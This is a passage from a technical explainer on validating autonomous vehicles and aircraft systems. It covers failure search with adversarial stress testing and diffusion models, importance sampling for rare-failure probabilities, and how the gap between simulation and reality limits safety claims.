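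The disturbances in this test were changes to the pixels. Searching over 128 pixel values every second would have been too difficult, so Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a program that can prove facts about small neural networks. For each picture, Marabou found the pixel changes, none larger than a limit δ, that would push the rudder command furthest in a given direction. In the simplest version, the search then only had to choose left or right each second.

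Pixel values ran from 0 to 1. With δ at 0.027, the search found no way to get the aircraft 10 metres off the centreline. It succeeded in 26 steps with δ at 0.028, and in 11 steps with δ at 0.040. At 0.035, pushing constantly to the left was not enough, but the search succeeded by turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left.

The failures also showed that the network was easiest to fool while the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. To check this, Julian and colleagues started the same attack from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed between dashes. Engineers can address this weakness, for instance by adding training pictures of the gaps.

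These failures are harder to accept as likely. Julian and colleagues calculate the probability of a disturbance from its size alone, so a pattern computed by Marabou counts as just as likely as random speckle of the same size. Their own comparison suggests the two are very different. When they replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random patterns at each step, with δ at 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline.

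Engineers can avoid this problem by varying the scene instead of the pixels. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes such a search on TaxiNet, a similar network from Boeing. A team at Berkeley searched over six parameters, including the aircraft's starting position and direction, so each failure was a complete scene from the simulator. Boeing did not tell the team which pictures it had trained the network on, so the team would not know in advance where the gaps were. The team retrained the network with the same number of pictures and the same training settings, so that a better result could not come from more data.

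### Looking for many failures at once

A system may have several unrelated weaknesses, and a search for the single most likely failure can keep returning the same one. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues try to sample from all the failures, each in proportion to its probability (*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, 2024). They use a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. Here, each example is a whole sequence of disturbances.

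The method begins with 10,000 sequences drawn from the disturbance model. The simulator runs each one and records how close it came to failure, and the diffusion model trains on the results. The diffusion model then generates 10,000 new sequences that should come closer to failure. The algorithm sets a new threshold that includes the closest 30 or 50 percent of these, retrains the diffusion model on all sequences so far that fall within the threshold, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches failure.

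Delecki and colleagues compared the diffusion model with adaptive stress testing on five problems. For each problem, they had already collected 1,000 real failures through random runs. One problem was a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in two million runs, so collecting its failures took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. After 100,000 runs of training, 91 percent of the sequences from adaptive stress testing made the lander miss, compared with 67 percent from the diffusion model. But the diffusion model's sequences closely matched 88 percent of the real failures, while those from adaptive stress testing matched 3 percent. The adaptive stress testing agent had found one way to make the lander miss and kept repeating it, a fault known as mode collapse.

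### A commercial truck

Most of these tests used research prototypes or simple driving models, which crash fairly often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried both methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The researchers came from Stanford and Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks and supported the work.

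In the scenario Warner and colleagues report, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. The planner receives a slightly wrong position for that vehicle at each time step. The researchers draw the errors from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) that widens with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road is 2 metres. With the same kind of noise, a textbook model of driver behaviour crashed in 40 percent of random runs, while the commercial planner never crashed in 2,000 runs.

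| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the noise | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | None | 2,000 | 0% | Not reported | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Both searches found collisions that random testing had missed. The percentages come from runs in which an algorithm chose the noise to cause a crash, so neither is the truck's failure rate. The diffusion model's low score may be partly due to its short training, since Delecki and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 to 100,000 runs.

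The collisions from adaptive stress testing were similar. Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns in 300 of them using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. The sideways errors followed nearly the same course every time, and the collisions fell into three groups. When the researchers averaged each group into a typical noise pattern and replayed it, the truck crashed again in every scenario they tried. The trained agent also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the cut-in happened 5 metres nearer or farther away.

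Warner and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model found likelier and more varied failures. The log-probabilities support the claim about likelihood. They differ by about 1,380, which means the diffusion model's noise was more probable by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰, although these are sums over many time steps and depend on how long each run lasted. The claim about variety has weaker support, because the diffusion model produced only nine collisions in evaluation and the analysis of patterns covered only collisions from adaptive stress testing.

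They also report that the diffusion model's failures were about as likely as ordinary random noise, even though 2,000 random runs produced no failure. Both can be true because a particular sequence can be as probable as any other and still belong to a rare kind. With a fair coin, a hundred heads in a row is exactly as probable as any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses, but nobody sees it happen because there are so many more mixed sequences. Similarly, a series of position errors that all point left can have the same log-probability as ordinary noise, yet random tests almost never draw a series of that kind. A failure that is "most likely" in this sense will not necessarily happen often.

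Of the nine collisions, Warner and colleagues class four as unavoidable and five as failures of the planner. They call a collision unavoidable if, at some point, the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared, which is harder than it physically can. But this point came on average only 0.23 seconds before impact, so braking earlier might have prevented those collisions too. The other five show that the truck could have stopped in time, but they don't prove that the planner reasoned badly, because it was working from false positions.

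### How far the truck result reaches

By the zero-failure bound, 2,000 random runs without a collision rule out only failure rates above about 0.15 percent per run. A planner that crashed on average once in every 2,000 of these cut-ins would have a 37 percent chance of passing all 2,000 runs. The study therefore does not show how rare the collisions are, or whether a somewhat longer random test would have found them.

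Warner and colleagues emphasise that each search needed just 300 runs to find failures, but the total was 1,300 including training. They also tried 15 combinations of settings for adaptive stress testing, at 300 runs each. With those 4,500 extra runs, the search took more runs than the random test it outperformed. A company that tests many scenarios could do the extra runs only once, provided that the same settings work for all of them.

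The noise model is also an assumption. Warner and colleagues did not measure real sensors. They treat the Gaussian as a specification and argue that if a sensor's errors are no larger than it allows, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This is reasonable for the size of each error, but the model also makes each error independent of the one before. Real errors can persist, as when a misaligned sensor places every vehicle half a metre too far left. Warner and colleagues found that a collision required a bias to the left, so a sensor with small but persistent errors could cause collisions far more often than their model implies.

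Most importantly, no perception network ran in these tests. The researchers took the other vehicle's true position from the simulator and altered it before passing it to the planner. A camera network can also miss a vehicle or report one that is not there, but the tests did not allow for either error. The researchers describe the planner as selecting paths by a hierarchy of rules and refining them by numerical optimisation. The study is good evidence that these searches work on a robust commercial planner, but it provides almost no evidence about the safety of the neural networks that would supply the planner with positions.

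### What a found failure proves

One failure refutes a claim that the system never violates its requirement under the simulated conditions. Engineers can replay the failure, trace its cause, and run the same scenario again after a fix. Whether it would happen on a real road depends on how realistic the simulator is.

Engineers have to judge whether a failure found by search matters. A simulated crash may depend on noise that no real sensor produces, or on another vehicle swerving in a way that no driver could avoid. Even a plausible failure may not justify changing the system, since a truck that brakes for every doubtful sensor reading will cause other accidents. Search results alone can't settle this trade-off because they don't show how often the situation arises.

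### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. The zero-failure bound does not apply, because it requires tests drawn at random from the operational profile, and a search algorithm selects which tests to run instead of drawing them that way.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that missed existing failures. In the simulation, a car crossed an intersection while another vehicle approached. The search used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a bell curve to the disturbances that came closest to a collision. For vehicles approaching from the south, it ran for about 32 hours and found no collisions. The failures were scattered too widely over the space of possible disturbances for a single bell curve to describe. Random simulation found 1,028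 collisions there, but took 707 million runs. A diffusion model was trained for 16 hours, and 21 percent of the disturbance sequences it generated caused a collision.

The settings of an algorithm can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In the trial runs on the truck, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 96 percent of runs with the standard learning rate, which controls how much the agent changes after each batch of experience. With a rate about three times higher, or six times lower, it caused collisions in only 3 percent. If the planner had been slightly safer, an engineer using either of those rates might have seen no collisions and taken that as evidence of safety.

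In the ACAS X tests, the search found more near collisions the longer it ran. When it found none, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether it had missed one or whether none was possible from that starting position.

One way engineers can make a search that finds no failures more informative is to add a reward term that penalises sequences similar to earlier ones. This counters mode collapse by pushing the agent away from failures it has already found. However, someone has to define similarity, and two sequences with very different noise may expose the same flaw.

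Testers can also use several algorithms, because one may find a failure that another misses. The intersection study supports this. But algorithms that share a disturbance model, like random tests that use it, can't find failures that depend on disturbances the model leaves out.

Testers also have to decide when to stop searching. Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures, which indicate how evenly the runs fill the space of possible disturbances or of situations the simulator can reach. A fast simulator can cover a small space completely, such as the million combinations of six scene parameters with ten values each. Larger spaces make this impossible. One problem that Delecki and colleagues studied, an automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, has 1,200 numbers in each sequence of disturbances. Even splitting each number's range in half gives about 10³⁶¹ combinations,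 and any feasible search would cover only a negligible fraction of them.

For large search spaces, engineers can stop when new runs add little coverage. However, coverage also levels off when the search gets stuck, even if there are situations it hasn't reached.

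## How can the probability of a rare failure be estimated with fewer runs?

Like a search for failures, importance sampling simulates dangerous cases more often than they really occur. But engineers record how much more often and correct for it afterwards, so they can still estimate how often the system would fail in use. If fog is 50 times as common in their simulator as in the operational profile, they count each crash in fog as one fiftieth of a crash.

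### Weighting the runs

Suppose a run depends on disturbances x, which have probability density p(x) under the disturbance model. Let f(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the average of f over runs drawn from p. Engineers pick another density q, the proposal, and both multiply and divide by it:

P(failure) = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q. Engineers can therefore draw N runs from q and compute

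P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

If q produces a disturbance 50 times too often, its weight w is 1/50, so the two factors cancel and the estimate is right on average. This only requires q to be above zero wherever a failure is possible.

Suppose a car measures its distance to the vehicle ahead. The measurement error follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car crashes if it overestimates the distance by more than 4.5. It crashes in about 3.4 of every million runs. Plain Monte Carlo testing needs about 29 million runs to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10 percent.

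Suppose engineers instead draw the errors from a normal distribution centred at 4.5, so that half of all runs crash. A run with error x has a weight of e^(10.125 − 4.5x), so a crash at x = 4.5 counts as 1/25,000 of a crash, and one at x = 5 as about 1/237,000. The average crash has a weight of 6.8 in a million, and since only half the runs crash, the estimate averages 3.4 in a million. About 510 runs give the same 10 percent error.

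### A failure region that nobody sampled

Suppose the car also crashes if it underestimates the distance by more than 4.5, because it brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits it. The true failure probability is now 6.8 in a million. With the proposal still centred at 4.5, the chance of drawing an error below −4.5 is about 1 in 10¹⁹, so in practice no run will include one. The engineers report a failure probability of half the true figure, 3.4 in a million, plus or minus 10 percent.

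The estimate is still unbiased. A run that landed at −4.5 would have a weight of about 16 trillion, and over enough repetitions such runs would bring the average up to the right value. This proposal would need about 7 × 10²⁰ runs to get within 10 percent of the truth, while plain sampling would need 15 million. The engineers can't see this in their 510 runs, because every crash they observe has a small weight and they calculate the error band from the same runs. A proposal with one bell curve at each end would again need about 510 runs, but only someone who knows about both regions would choose it.

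*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) warns that a proposal that misses part of the failure region can have unstable weights, while one that spreads too widely wastes runs on irrelevant cases. Spreading too widely is more harmful when there are more disturbances, because a run's weight is the product of one factor per disturbance.

Suppose a failure depends on only a few disturbances, but the proposal draws all of them from bell curves that are 20 percent too wide. Each irrelevant disturbance then multiplies the run's weight by a random factor. With 10 disturbances, a run whose weight is one standard deviation above typical (on a logarithmic scale) counts 2.7 times as much as a typical run. This ratio rises to 22 with 100 disturbances and to about 48,000 with 1,200, the number in the F-16 problem that Delecki and colleagues studied. A handful of runs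 then determines the estimate, and another batch may give a very different answer.

### Approaching the failures in stages

Engineers rarely know in advance where the failures are, so adaptive methods use early runs to choose a better proposal distribution for later ones. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, did this for cars by fitting a smooth density to simulation results.

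The cross-entropy method, which the previous section described as a search, can also estimate a probability:

1. Draw 1,000 runs, at first from the disturbance model itself.
2. Rank them by how close they came to failure, and keep the closest 10 percent.
3. Fit a new proposal to those runs, weighting each by p/q so that the fit reflects how likely it really is.
4. Repeat until at least 10 percent of the runs fail. Then fit the proposal to the failures alone, draw a fresh batch, and compute the weighted estimate.

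In the example where the car crashes only if it overestimates the distance, the centre of the proposal moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.7. The final batch again needs about 510 runs.

The result depends on whether the chosen family of proposals can match the shape of the failure region. Wang and colleagues found that a single bell curve matched it poorly when vehicles approached their simulated intersection from the north. The cross-entropy method drew too many failures from the middle of the region, where they were relatively rare, and too few from the far left and right. Weights correct for this on average, but the few runs from the edges have large weights, which make the estimate unstable.

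Multilevel splitting, or subset simulation, treats a small probability as a product of larger ones and doesn't use weights. Engineers draw 1,000 runs from the disturbance model, score each by how close it came to failure, and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those 100 scores becomes a threshold. The engineers make small random changes to the surviving runs until they have 1,000 again, rejecting any run that scores below the threshold and keeping the rest in proportion to their probability under the disturbance model. Then they set a new threshold and repeat. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes the general idea as sampling gradually closer to the failure region.

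In the car example, the thresholds are about 1.3, 2.3, 3.1, 3.7 and 4.3, and a tenth of the runs at each stage pass that stage's threshold. Of the runs beyond the last threshold, 34 percent are beyond 4.5. The estimate is therefore 0.1⁵ × 0.34, or 3.4 in a million.

| Method | Runs for 10 percent error in the one-sided example | What engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 29 million | The disturbance model |
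| Importance sampling centred at 4.5 | 510 | Knowledge of where the failures are |
| Cross-entropy method | About 3,500 | A score for closeness to failure |
| Multilevel splitting | At least 26,000 | A score for closeness to failure |

The figure for splitting is a minimum because it assumes that the altered runs are independent, although they resemble the runs they came from.

Both staged methods depend on near misses to lead them to a failure. Suppose a perception network detects a pedestrian from far away in every run, except when a reflection in a shop window makes it miss her completely. Runs with slightly different light would look safe, so the methods would have no reason to keep them. The estimate would leave out this kind of crash, as in the two-sided example.

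### Predicting the result of the next run

Some simulators report only whether the system failed, so the staged methods cannot rank the runs. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) designed a method for this case in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. It fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the system's inputs and outputs. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure at an untested point from the results at nearby points. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the tested points.

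In each round, the algorithm selects three new runs:

- One is where the surrogate is most uncertain, so that the search covers the whole space.
- One is on the predicted boundary between passing and failing.
- One is a random draw from the predicted failure region, with likelier conditions drawn more often.

At first, the algorithm also favours likely conditions when it chooses the uncertain point and the boundary point, but this bias fades over time. The simulator performs the three runs, and the algorithm refits the surrogate to all the results so far. At the end, it evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid and adds up the probabilities of the grid points where the surrogate predicts failure. This last step takes almost no computation because it doesn't use the simulator.

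Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator generated the images from the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The operational model used a normal distribution for the angle, with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and made short distances more likely than long ones. A run counted as a failure if the network failed to detect the runway.

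After 999 runs, 571 of them failures, the estimated failure probability was 0.58 percent. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs, which would give a relative error of about 40 percent at best. Reducing that error to 10 percent would have taken about 17,000 runs.

The true failure probability of the runway detector is unknown, so the accuracy of the 0.58 percent estimate is uncertain. The best evidence for its accuracy comes from an artificial problem that Moss and colleagues built with a similar failure region. With the same number of runs, their method came within 0.7 percent of the true answer, while four standard ways of spreading runs over the space gave errors of 26 to 58 percent. On another test problem, with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs, the three rules together gave an error of 3.6 percent. Choosing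 only boundary points gave an error of 94 percent, because the algorithm can use all its runs refining the edge of one region and never search for the other.

The runway problem has only two dimensions, and the grid had 500 points along each. With six parameters, such as time of day and weather, a grid that fine would have about 10¹⁶ points, so engineers would need another way to compute the total. They would also need many more runs to find every failure region. Xwing, which funded the work and was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, was using the method to supplement the usual DO-178C procedures in its FAA certification effort.

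### Training the traffic

On a road, the disturbances include everything that nearby drivers do. To limit the problem, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, altered the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time. Every tenth of a second, their simulator identifies the vehicle most able to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The rest of the traffic follows distributions learned from recorded driving.

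To calculate a run's weight, divide each manoeuvre's natural probability by its probability in the test, then multiply these ratios across all time steps. At most steps the ratio is close to 1, so the weights vary less than they would if every vehicle behaved unusually all the time.

The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the crash estimate varies less. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task because so few moments are relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the training data from the irrelevant moments, which is why they call the method dense. In the two-lane highway experiment, this removed 99.8 percent of the time steps.

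In that experiment, each test covered 400 metres. Feng and colleagues needed 190 million tests in natural traffic to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but uneven weights made the reduction in tests roughly ten times smaller than that. These counts exclude training, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the same trained traffic gave an accurate estimate for another driving model without retraining, so engineers can reuse it for several systems.

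The largest speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from tests of a real car on two tracks in Michigan. The car drove on an empty track while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same 30 percent precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Feng and colleagues replaced their detailed traffic model with a simpler one for these tests, because even the accelerated tests would otherwise have been too much work for a university group. The car received the positions of virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests did not examine whether its own sensors would have detected them. The traffic model also left out weather and other conditions.

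Feng and colleagues also found that a learned sampler can underestimate risk. One version gave too low an estimate because the network learned only from traffic that it controlled. If it rarely selected a manoeuvre that led to crashes, it had little chance of learning about those crashes, and its reward could favour avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a constant 1 percent probability of a dangerous manoeuvre, whatever the network had learned. To check the final estimates, they ran 234 million tests in natural traffic. This was possible in a fast, simplified simulator, but importance sampling is most useful where such a check is impractical.

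In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to generate test scenarios. They multiply the model's probability density by e^(βS), where S scores how close a scenario comes to failure and β sets how much the score matters. For example, multiplying the standard normal density by e^(4.5x) and rescaling it moves its centre from 0 to 4.5. They prove that this method makes failures more common whenever failing scenarios tend to score higher than others.

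In tests with a line of five simulated cars, the method needed 10 to 18 simulations on average to make two cars come too close, while a competing method needed about 110. These counts exclude the 4,000 example runs used to train the diffusion model. The method never found a violation of three of the ten requirements for an automatic transmission. Two of those concerned gear changes, where many different inputs had the same score, so the scores could not guide the search.

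Khandait and colleagues describe their method as importance sampling, as do Warner and colleagues in their truck study, but neither group reports a failure probability. To estimate one, engineers would need weights relative to the real disturbance model. The diffusion model only approximates that model, and Khandait and colleagues warn that a larger β may amplify the approximation errors.

### The cost of a guarantee

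The 10 percent error bands in these examples assume that the sampled runs show how much the weights really vary. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that holds for any finite number of runs, even if the sampler missed a failure region. They draw a share α of the runs from a proposal focused on predicted failures and the rest from the ordinary disturbance model. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β (here β is the allowed chance of error), the failure probability is at most

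Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and N is the number of runs. Besides bounded weights, the guarantee requires independent runs and densities that engineers can compute exactly.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a braking car and a small drone, both of which failed in about 1 run in 100. The drone's true failure rate was about 1.37 percent. With a million runs each, the bound gave an upper limit of 1.38 percent and plain sampling gave 1.43 percent.

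The saving in runs disappears when engineers only want to show that a failure is very rare. At 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 8.6W/N, which is 8.6 divided by the expected number of runs drawn from the ordinary disturbance model (N/W). To certify a failure probability below one in a million, engineers therefore need at least 8.6 million ordinary runs, more than the 3 million that the zero-failure bound requires.

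A better formula could reduce the 8.6, but not below about 3. Without further assumptions, a failure region with a probability of one in a million could lie where the focused proposal never samples. Only ordinary runs would reach it, and it takes 3 million of them to have a 95 percent chance of doing so. Importance sampling can certify a low failure probability with far fewer runs only if engineers have other reasons to believe they know where all the failures are.

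### Errors in the disturbance model

Even a valid guarantee covers only sampling error, not errors in the disturbance model p. Engineers have to build that model from expert knowledge or real-world data, as Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* explains. If p understates the probability of the disturbances that cause failure by a factor of ten, the estimate will also be ten times too low, however many runs they do.

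Small errors in the model can have this effect. If the measurement error in the one-sided example has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the probability that it exceeds 4.5 rises from 3.4 to 21.5 in a million. A 10 percent error in the standard deviation therefore makes the estimate more than six times too low.

A few hundred independent measurements would reveal an error of that size in the standard deviation. The shape of the tail is harder to check. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a sensor with a loose connection, and such readings have a standard deviation of 3. The crash probability is then about 70 in a million, 20 times the original estimate. A sample of 1,000 readings would contain about one such reading, and two times out of three that reading would lie within the range of the ordinary ones.

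Engineers can test how much such assumptions matter without rerunning the simulator. They keep the results, replace p in the weights with another disturbance model, and recompute the estimate. This works as long as the original runs cover the failures that are likely under the new model. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate for the runway detector depends largely on the operational model, and they suggest learning that model from flight data.

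The recalculation shows how much the estimate changes, but only real data can show which disturbance model is right. Engineers would need about 29 million independent readings to measure how often an error exceeds 4.5 to within 10 percent, without assuming the shape of the tail. That is as many readings as the simulated runs that importance sampling saved. A sensor that takes ten readings a second would produce that number in about five weeks, but successive readings are rarely independent.

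## When can a simulated test replace a real one?

The methods described so far all assume that a test would have the same result on the road as in the simulator. The difference between what happens in a simulation and what would happen in the real world is called the reality gap. A simulator that is easier than the road hides failures and gives engineers false confidence, while a harder one raises false alarms, so engineers waste time on faults the real car doesn't have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms in a survey of 235 studies.

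A simulated test can replace a real one for a particular claim if engineers can show that both would lead to the same conclusion. Simulation credibility is how well they have shown this. The same simulator can be credible for a claim about stopping distance on a dry road but not for one about detecting pedestrians in the rain.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Some of the gap between simulated and real tests comes from vehicle physics. A simulator calculates the car's motion from a model of its tyres, brakes and steering. Any such model leaves things out, which may include worn brake pads or a short delay before the steering responds.

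Simulated sensor data are too clean. A rendered image may lack the lens dirt, wet-road glare and electronic noise found in images from a real camera.

Other people are harder to model than machines. If engineers replay recorded traffic, the other drivers repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the car under test does. When the test car brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may drive into it, and the simulator reports a crash that a real driver would have avoided. If engineers instead program the other drivers to give way politely, the simulator will miss crashes with drivers who don't give way.

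Finally, the choice of scenarios or the disturbance model can be wrong even if every scene is simulated perfectly, as with the simulator that never generated fallen trees.

Errors in a simulation can cancel out. If the simulated brakes are too strong and the simulated drivers too reckless, the crash rate may be right by accident. The simulated rate will then be wrong for a new version of the car that brakes differently.

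### Why images matter more to a neural network

A hand-written planner receives a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. If the simulator gets those numbers right, the planner behaves as it would on the road, even if the simulator's graphics are crude, so Warner and colleagues could test a truck's planner without rendering any images.

A perception network learns whatever pixel patterns lower its training loss, and some of these may be details that no person would notice, such as the grain of a particular camera. Small differences between simulated and real pixels can also add up. Suppose a node sums 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. If every simulated pixel is off by 0.01, nobody will see the difference, but the sum can shift by up to 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. A renderer's errors are systematic, so they may not cancel as random errors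 mostly would.

Practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judged a simulator by its purpose. They thought a simulator good enough for testing planning might be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured the gap between simulated and real tests with a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11-metre indoor track. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's. Three different neural networks steered the car from its camera images. Each could drive 50 laps without leaving the road, both in simulation and in reality.

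The researchers then corrupted the images while the car was driving, in 19 ways such as blur, artificial snow and changes in contrast, each at five strengths. The car drove one lap in each of the two environments for every combination, which gave 285 matched pairs. The researchers scored each failure by how badly the car left the track and how early in the lap.

| Outcome of the matched laps | Corrupted images | Adversarial images |
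|---|---|---|
| Same severity in both | 165 (58%) | 20 (56%) |
| Worse in reality | 76 (27%) | 0 |
| Worse in simulation | 44 (15%) | 16 (44%) |

The adversarial images contained a pattern calculated to mislead the network. These attacks worked better in simulation than in reality, while ordinary corruption did more harm in reality. Engineers can't correct this simulator's results with a single safety factor because the direction of the error depends on the kind of test.

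For safety evidence, the most important mismatches are tests that a system passes in simulation but fails in reality. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 tests that the car had passed in simulation, and it failed 25 of them on the real track. Their totals imply that only about one in ten simulated failures became a pass on the track, so a simulated failure was a much better guide to reality than a simulated pass. However, the tests were harsh, and the real car failed 72 percent of the laps with corrupted images. Easier tests would change both mismatch rates.

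The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers trained each network once on real images and once on simulated ones, so the two versions had the same design but different weights. They also ran only one lap per combination, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance.

On laps with clean images, the steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable. But the simulated and real cars took different paths, and the real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Engineers who compared only the network's outputs would have missed these differences.

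The simulation was still useful for deciding which real tests to run. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by switching off random nodes and seeing how much the steering command varied. If they had used the real track only for the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures that the simulation missed. They would not have found the other four, so this method can't certify the tests it skips.

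### The same network in four settings

In a later experiment, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) trained a network on real camera images to steer a model car around obstacles, and used the same weights in every test setting. They also tested a modular system that finds obstacles by grouping points from a depth sensor according to fixed rules, then passes the obstacles' positions to a hand-written planner.

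The tests ran in pure simulation, in reality and in two hybrid settings. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car drives around a room but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, it receives its own sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
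|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

In every test on the harder course, the network failed in simulation but not in reality. It also failed when it controlled the real car using simulated images, so the images caused the false alarms, not the simulated physics. In the unfamiliar room, simulation made the network look safer than it was, probably because it did not reproduce how different the real room looked.

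The modular system failed half its real runs on the harder course but none of its simulated runs. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in both settings. Realistic sensor data therefore matter for hand-written perception too. The simulated physics were poor, with left turns 45 percent too tight, but this mattered less here because the planner steers towards the next point on its route and corrects its errors as it goes.

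These numbers are small, but the result on the network's harder course is strong evidence that simulation and reality have different failure rates. If the rates were the same, all five failures would fall on the simulated side only once in 252 times. The same calculation gives one in 26 for the modular system and one in 20 for the unfamiliar room. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their graphics are not fully photorealistic. They expect full-size cars and industrial simulators to show similar problems, though to a different degree.

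Mixed reality matched the real results best, but its camera images are mostly real. It also needs a real car, a real room and, in this case, motion-capture cameras to track the car, so engineers can't use it for millions of tests.

### Checking a simulator

To validate a simulator, engineers drive a manoeuvre on a test track, reproduce it in simulation with the same software, and compare the results. They need several runs of each, because real runs also differ from each other.

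One way to measure the difference between simulation and reality is the Fréchet distance, which compares two paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, it is the length of the shortest lead that would let them both reach the end. In the 2025 experiment, the network's path on the harder course was 3.25 metres from the real one in pure simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality. For images, the structural similarity index compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 if the images are identical. Compared with real images of obstacles, the simulator's images scored 0.21 and the mixed-reality images 0.93.

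A simulator can score poorly on realism and still give the correct test result. The same simulator, with the same unrealistic images, agreed with reality on the easy course and was wrong every time on the harder one. Small errors can matter just as much when the result is close. At 20 metres per second, a 50-millisecond braking delay moves the stopping point by a metre, which turns a pass into a failure only if the car had less than a metre to spare.

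Engineers have to trace how an error in the simulated sensor data affects the car's behaviour, and then whether it changes the test result. Few researchers collect the data needed to do this. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed the literature and found 107 studies that compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 that measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three covered sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together, and these did not necessarily connect them.

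### Carrying the error through to the safety claim

Every real failure either shows up in simulation or is hidden by it. The failure rates in the two environments are therefore linked by

P(fails in reality) ≤ P(fails in simulation) + P(passes in simulation but fails in reality)

Engineers can measure the simulated failure rate as precisely as their computers allow, but only matched runs can put an upper bound on the rate of hidden failures. Suppose they draw 300 matched runs from the operational profile and find no hidden failures. By the zero-failure bound, the hidden failure rate is below about 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence. They can't claim a real failure rate below 1 in 100, even after a billion simulated passes. To get the bound down to one in a million, they would need 3 million matched runs, each of which includes a real test, so the simulator would not reduce the amount of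 real testing.

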